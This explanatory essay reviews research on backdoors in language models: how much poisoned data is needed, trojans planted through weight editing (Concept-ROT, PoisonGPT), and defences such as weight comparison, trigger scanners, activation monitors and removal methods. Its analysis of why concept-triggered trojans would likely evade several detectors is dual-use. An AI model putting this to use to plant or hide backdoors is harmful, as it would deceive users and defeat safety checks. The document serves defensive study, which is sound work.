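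More complex behaviours can require much more poisoned data. The 250 documents only taught models to produce gibberish, and Souly and colleagues left open whether harder behaviours would need more. Pallakonda and colleagues found that models never learned their harmful action with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and commonly learned it only with about 1,000 or more.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, attempted a harder attack. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then trained the models further on clean data to work as agents, and tested whether the agents would run an attacker's command. In their main experiments, poison made up 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, again 100 million tokens. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts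 on 92.7% of test prompts. With the same amount of poison but a rare string of characters as the trigger, it did so on only 10.5% of prompts.

Some backdoors still take a great deal of data, but others need only a small, nearly constant number of documents, including those fine-tuned into a finished model to bypass refusals. For bypassing refusals, the main work ROT saves the attacker is collecting benign examples and balancing them against the poisoned ones to keep the behaviour tied to its trigger.

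## Who is exposed, and whether an edited model can be detected

Grimes and colleagues consider an attacker who edits an open model and posts it on a public repository such as Hugging Face. The people most exposed are therefore those who download re-uploaded copies from accounts they know little about, and those who use products built on such copies. People who use a model through its developer's own service are exposed only if an insider or intruder changes the weights there.

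In 2023, the French company Mithril Security demonstrated this route with PoisonGPT. The company used ROME to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon, then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the account name of its original developer, EleutherAI, with one letter missing. In a 2025 position paper, Paul Youssef and colleagues argued that editing methods suit attackers because they take little compute and are hard to notice, and because repositories let people share altered models without verification.

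The harm depends on the planted behaviour. A refusal bypass is of little use to an attacker who could run an open model privately and strip out its refusals. It matters more when someone else deploys the model, for example as a company's chatbot that answers harmful questions on one subject for anyone who asks. Grimes and colleagues also mention trojans that would hurt ordinary users, such as ones that produce insecure code for a particular programming framework or negative answers about a particular company, but they didn't build either one.

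A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can show that a download is identical to the file the developer released, and a digital signature can show who released it. Either would expose an edited copy that someone passes off as the original. Both are less useful for a fine-tuned or compressed version, which legitimately differs from the original, and a valid signature from an unknown publisher doesn't show how the weights behave.

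Grimes and colleagues didn't run a trojan detector on their edited models. They suspected that analysing the weights might reveal the edit and that defences designed for fixed triggers might miss a concept trigger, and they recommended that others test both conjectures. Most evidence on detection comes from edited facts and other kinds of trojan, so applying it to Concept-ROT takes some inference.

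### Comparing the model with the original

A defender who has the original weights can subtract them from the suspect model's weights. After a Concept-ROT edit, only one matrix differs, and the difference has rank one, apart from rounding. Ordinary fine-tuning rarely leaves this pattern because it usually changes many matrices.

The difference between the edited and original weights also contains information about the trigger. In ROME's formula, the change is Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ. Multiplying it by C gives Λk∗ᵀ, in which every row is a multiple of the key. Sun, Luo and colleagues used this to recover edited facts in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026). They were worried about privacy because if a developer edits a model to remove Alice's phone number, the weight change may reveal that the edit was about Alice.

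One method for identifying edited subjects starts with a list of possible subjects. It puts each one into a generic sentence, runs the original model on it, and measures how closely the resulting vector aligns with the key direction. This works because a subject's vector stays much the same across sentences. On Llama-3-8B, the method recovered more than 99% of the edited subjects. A further step recovers the rest of the edited statement by finding the wording for which the edit most reduced the model's uncertainty about the next word.

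The search can only find the true subject if that subject is on the list. Sun and colleagues edited facts rather than planting trojans. They also describe a way to disguise the key direction, so a failed search wouldn't prove a model is clean.

The same algebra should apply to Concept-ROT, although this is an inference, not an experimental result. Its key is a multiple of the concept vector, so the difference between the two matrices should reveal what the trigger responds to. A defender might not need C. They could run questions on many subjects through the model, multiply the vector that enters the edited layer by the difference matrix, and see which subjects produce the largest changes. They would have to check the direction of each change as well as its size, since prompts with strongly negative concept scores can also produce large changes. The test might point to "physical science"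 when the attacker had chosen chemistry, but testers would still know where to look.

Someone who has the original model can simply use it, so comparing it with a suspect model is more useful to a repository screening uploads or an investigator trying to learn what an attacker intended. The comparison is harder if the suspect model has been fine-tuned, because the difference between the two models' weights then combines the edit with all the changes from training.

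### Working from the edited weights alone

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* covers the case where the defender has no original model to compare against. Its method feeds the edited model a fixed, meaningless input and trains the weights around the edited matrix until the model outputs the edit's new answer, such as "Paris" for an edit that moves the Space Needle there. The method is trained on 600 matrices with known edits, then tested on whether it can recover the new answer from edits it hasn't seen, including edits about unfamiliar kinds of relation.

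To reverse an edit, the method splits the edited matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by size, and removes the largest. The idea is that a ROME edit makes its new answer so prominent that the edit dominates these pieces. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece pointed in almost the same direction as the edit (cosine similarity 0.98). In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several pieces.

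| Model | New answer identified | New answer identified, unfamiliar relations | Original answer restored (best result) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 99.7% | 94.5% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 91.2% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 87.5% | 62.9% |

The results are impressive for a method that works without the original matrix, but it reversed the edits clearly less reliably on the newer models. With 15 pieces removed, Qwen2.5 still gave the edited answer to about a quarter of the prompts.

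Tracing may not work as well on trojans. It was trained to output the one new answer each edit inserts, but a refusal bypass has no single answer, so it would probably need training on trojaned matrices. Reversal looks more promising because it doesn't depend on knowing what the edit does. But it would only work if the trojan's rank-one change dominated the largest pieces of the edited matrix, as the fact edits did in GPT-2 XL. Removing those pieces also discards part of the original matrix.

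### Searching for a trigger with no fixed wording

Many detectors try to find the trigger itself. In ToxScreen, Hughes and colleagues assume that the defender has the suspect weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no clean model for comparison. Their simplest method adds one candidate string at a time to about 150 test prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the behaviour appears. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

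However, the researchers had put the planted trigger into the pool of about 24,000 candidates, so the test measured only whether a trigger stands out once the defender tries it. Even then, it sometimes didn't stand out. In one model with a refusal bypass, it ranked 345th because many other strings also got the model to comply. Three methods that used optimisation to construct a trigger never recovered the planted one and found general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

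ToxScreen also includes a trojan that makes the model negative about a particular person whenever that person comes up. Hughes and colleagues describe it as invisible to searches over tokens, and to any defender who doesn't already suspect the target. A trojan triggered by computer science poses the same problem. A search might find that adding a word such as "algorithm" to a harmful question raises its concept score enough to set off the behaviour, but that word would only be an example of the subject, because there is no exact trigger phrase to recover. The Biden trigger spread to Trump and Obama, which suggests that finding inputs close to the trigger can still help a defender.

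Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) argues that a practical detector must make no assumptions about the trigger or the behaviour. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that nearly meets this standard. Fine-tuned backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so the scanner gets the model to repeat some of this data, picks out recurring strings, and tests whether any of them act as a trigger. Signs of a trigger include low attention from the prompt's other tokens to the trigger's tokens and unusually predictable output.

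The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted reply and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. These are strong results for fixed triggers trained into a model, but Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their study largely excludes triggers that vary with context.

The scanner would probably fail against Concept-ROT at its first step. The attacker uses the example prompts to calculate two vectors and never trains the model on them, so the model has little opportunity to memorise them. Any examples that did leak would be questions about a subject, with no repeated string to extract. The scanner's final step would also need changing, because it scores only fixed replies and insecure code, not refusals.

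### Testing one subject at a time

Unlike a secret password, a concept trigger responds to ordinary prompts, so a tester can set it off without knowing that it exists. In the experiment where the trojan made Gemma models answer "No.", the models edited with control prompts gave that reply to between 80.4% and 99.2% of test questions on the target subject. The lowest rate was for chemistry, and even there a tester who asked three randomly chosen chemistry questions would have less than a 1% chance of missing the trojan.

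A refusal bypass is harder to expose because harmless questions don't reveal it. The tester has to ask questions the model should refuse, sorted by subject, and compare the refusal rates across subjects. Even the unedited Gemma answered 15 of the 159 HarmBench questions, so some compliance is normal. But if a model answers about one in ten harmful questions on most subjects and eight in ten on computer security, even ten questions per subject would usually show the difference.

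This approach works only if the trigger subject is on the list. Computer science is an obvious subject to test, but a particular company or programming framework is not, and an attacker can choose something narrower still. The tester also has to recognise the triggered behaviour. Insecure code may look fine until someone analyses it, and a slightly negative answer about a company may look like an honest opinion.

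When the key scale is high, only the prompts with the highest concept scores trigger the trojan, so testers should use questions that are clearly about each subject. A question about the sociology of social networks, for example, would be a poor test because it received a low score, even though the Concept-ROT dataset counts it as computer science.

Automated comparison could help when testers know neither the trigger nor the behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) presents a method for this case that uses a second, publicly available model. The method is also aimed at behaviour that depends on the topic, such as censorship. In a post about it, *You can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to ...*, the team acknowledges that the method has high recall but low precision and flags many groups of prompts that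 are only close to the trigger. Those near matches could still help with a concept trigger, because they would show the tester which subject to examine.

### Looking for signs inside the model

Some detectors monitor a model's activations while it answers. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They gave the same triggered prompts to clean and backdoored versions of a model and looked for the features that changed most. Five features were among the most changed for at least two of three quite different backdoors, which suggests the backdoors shared part of their internal mechanism.

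The team then trained a classifier on one refusal bypass and used it unchanged to detect triggered prompts in models with other backdoors. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random triggered prompt above a random clean one, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models. That is better than the 0.50 expected from guessing, but a monitor this accurate would miss many triggered prompts or raise many false alarms.

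The evidence is weaker for edited models. Suppressing one of the shared features reduced the success rate of a fine-tuned sentiment backdoor by 96%. When BadEdit had planted the sentiment backdoor, suppressing the most effective of the five features reduced the success rate by only 42%. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that edited backdoors may rely partly on other mechanisms. They also needed a clean copy of the model to find the features, although the finished classifier could be applied elsewhere.

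If a Concept-ROT trigger is computer science, a feature for that subject might separate triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly, but it would do so in a clean model too. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models in which trigger words switch the output from English to another language, and found that features that detect a trigger often don't control the behaviour. A monitor would therefore have to detect what happens after the model recognises the subject, such as the suppression of a refusal.

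### Removing a trojan without finding it

A defender might prefer to treat every downloaded model as suspect and try to clean it. Grimes and colleagues tested the most obvious method, further safety training, by fine-tuning the models that had a refusal bypass on prompts paired with safe responses. The attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 93.1% to 91.2%, and the largest drop across all five models was 5.1 percentage points.

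This test used a fixed trigger word, which the safety data was unlikely to contain, so the training could reinforce refusals without activating the trojan. A concept trigger might be easier to remove. Safety data often includes harmful questions about computers, which would activate a computer science trojan, so the training would teach the model to refuse even when the trojan is active. Grimes and colleagues didn't test this, so their result is only weak evidence of how well a concept trigger would survive safety training.

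Fine-tuning sometimes weakens edited trojans. *Lethe* compared several defences on models that classify film reviews. Fine-tuning on clean reviews reduced the success rate of a ROME-based trojan from 100% to 5.2% in Llama-2, but only from 99.5% to 69.4% in GPT-2 XL. This may have worked better than general safety training because the clean data came from the same task that the trojan disrupted.

Lethe's own method trains a clean model on a small amount of trusted data and merges its weights with those of the suspect model. It also adds dictionary definitions of important words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. The method lowered the success rate of the same two ROME-based trojans to 0% and 0.5%, and of BadEdit in Llama-2 to 1.6%. *Lethe* also reports strong results against attacks that use a topic as the trigger, including Virtual Prompt Injection, but those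 attacks poison the training data. The experiments don't include a trojan that is inserted by editing and triggered by a topic.

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose a remedy called Locphylax, which plants two more backdoors in the suspect model. The defender knows their triggers and trains the model to represent them similarly in its last layer. The model then tends to represent an unknown backdoor in the same way and respond to it with the same planted reply. The defender then trains the model to give normal answers to the known triggers, which also removes the unknown backdoor. The average attack success rate fell to 4.41%, with less than a 0.5% change in ordinary performance. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) also report that unlearning backdoors can generalise, and propose this as a way to remove unknown triggers.

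In the Locphylax experiments, the trojan inserted by model editing was a BadEdit attack with a one-word trigger on a news classification task. Lin and colleagues found that triggered prompts formed a group well outside the normal range of activations, and their explanation of the method builds on this finding. A prompt containing a strange word might well stand apart in this way, but it is uncertain whether prompts with a concept trigger would, because an ordinary question about computer science might produce normal activations, at least until the trojan changes the model's response.
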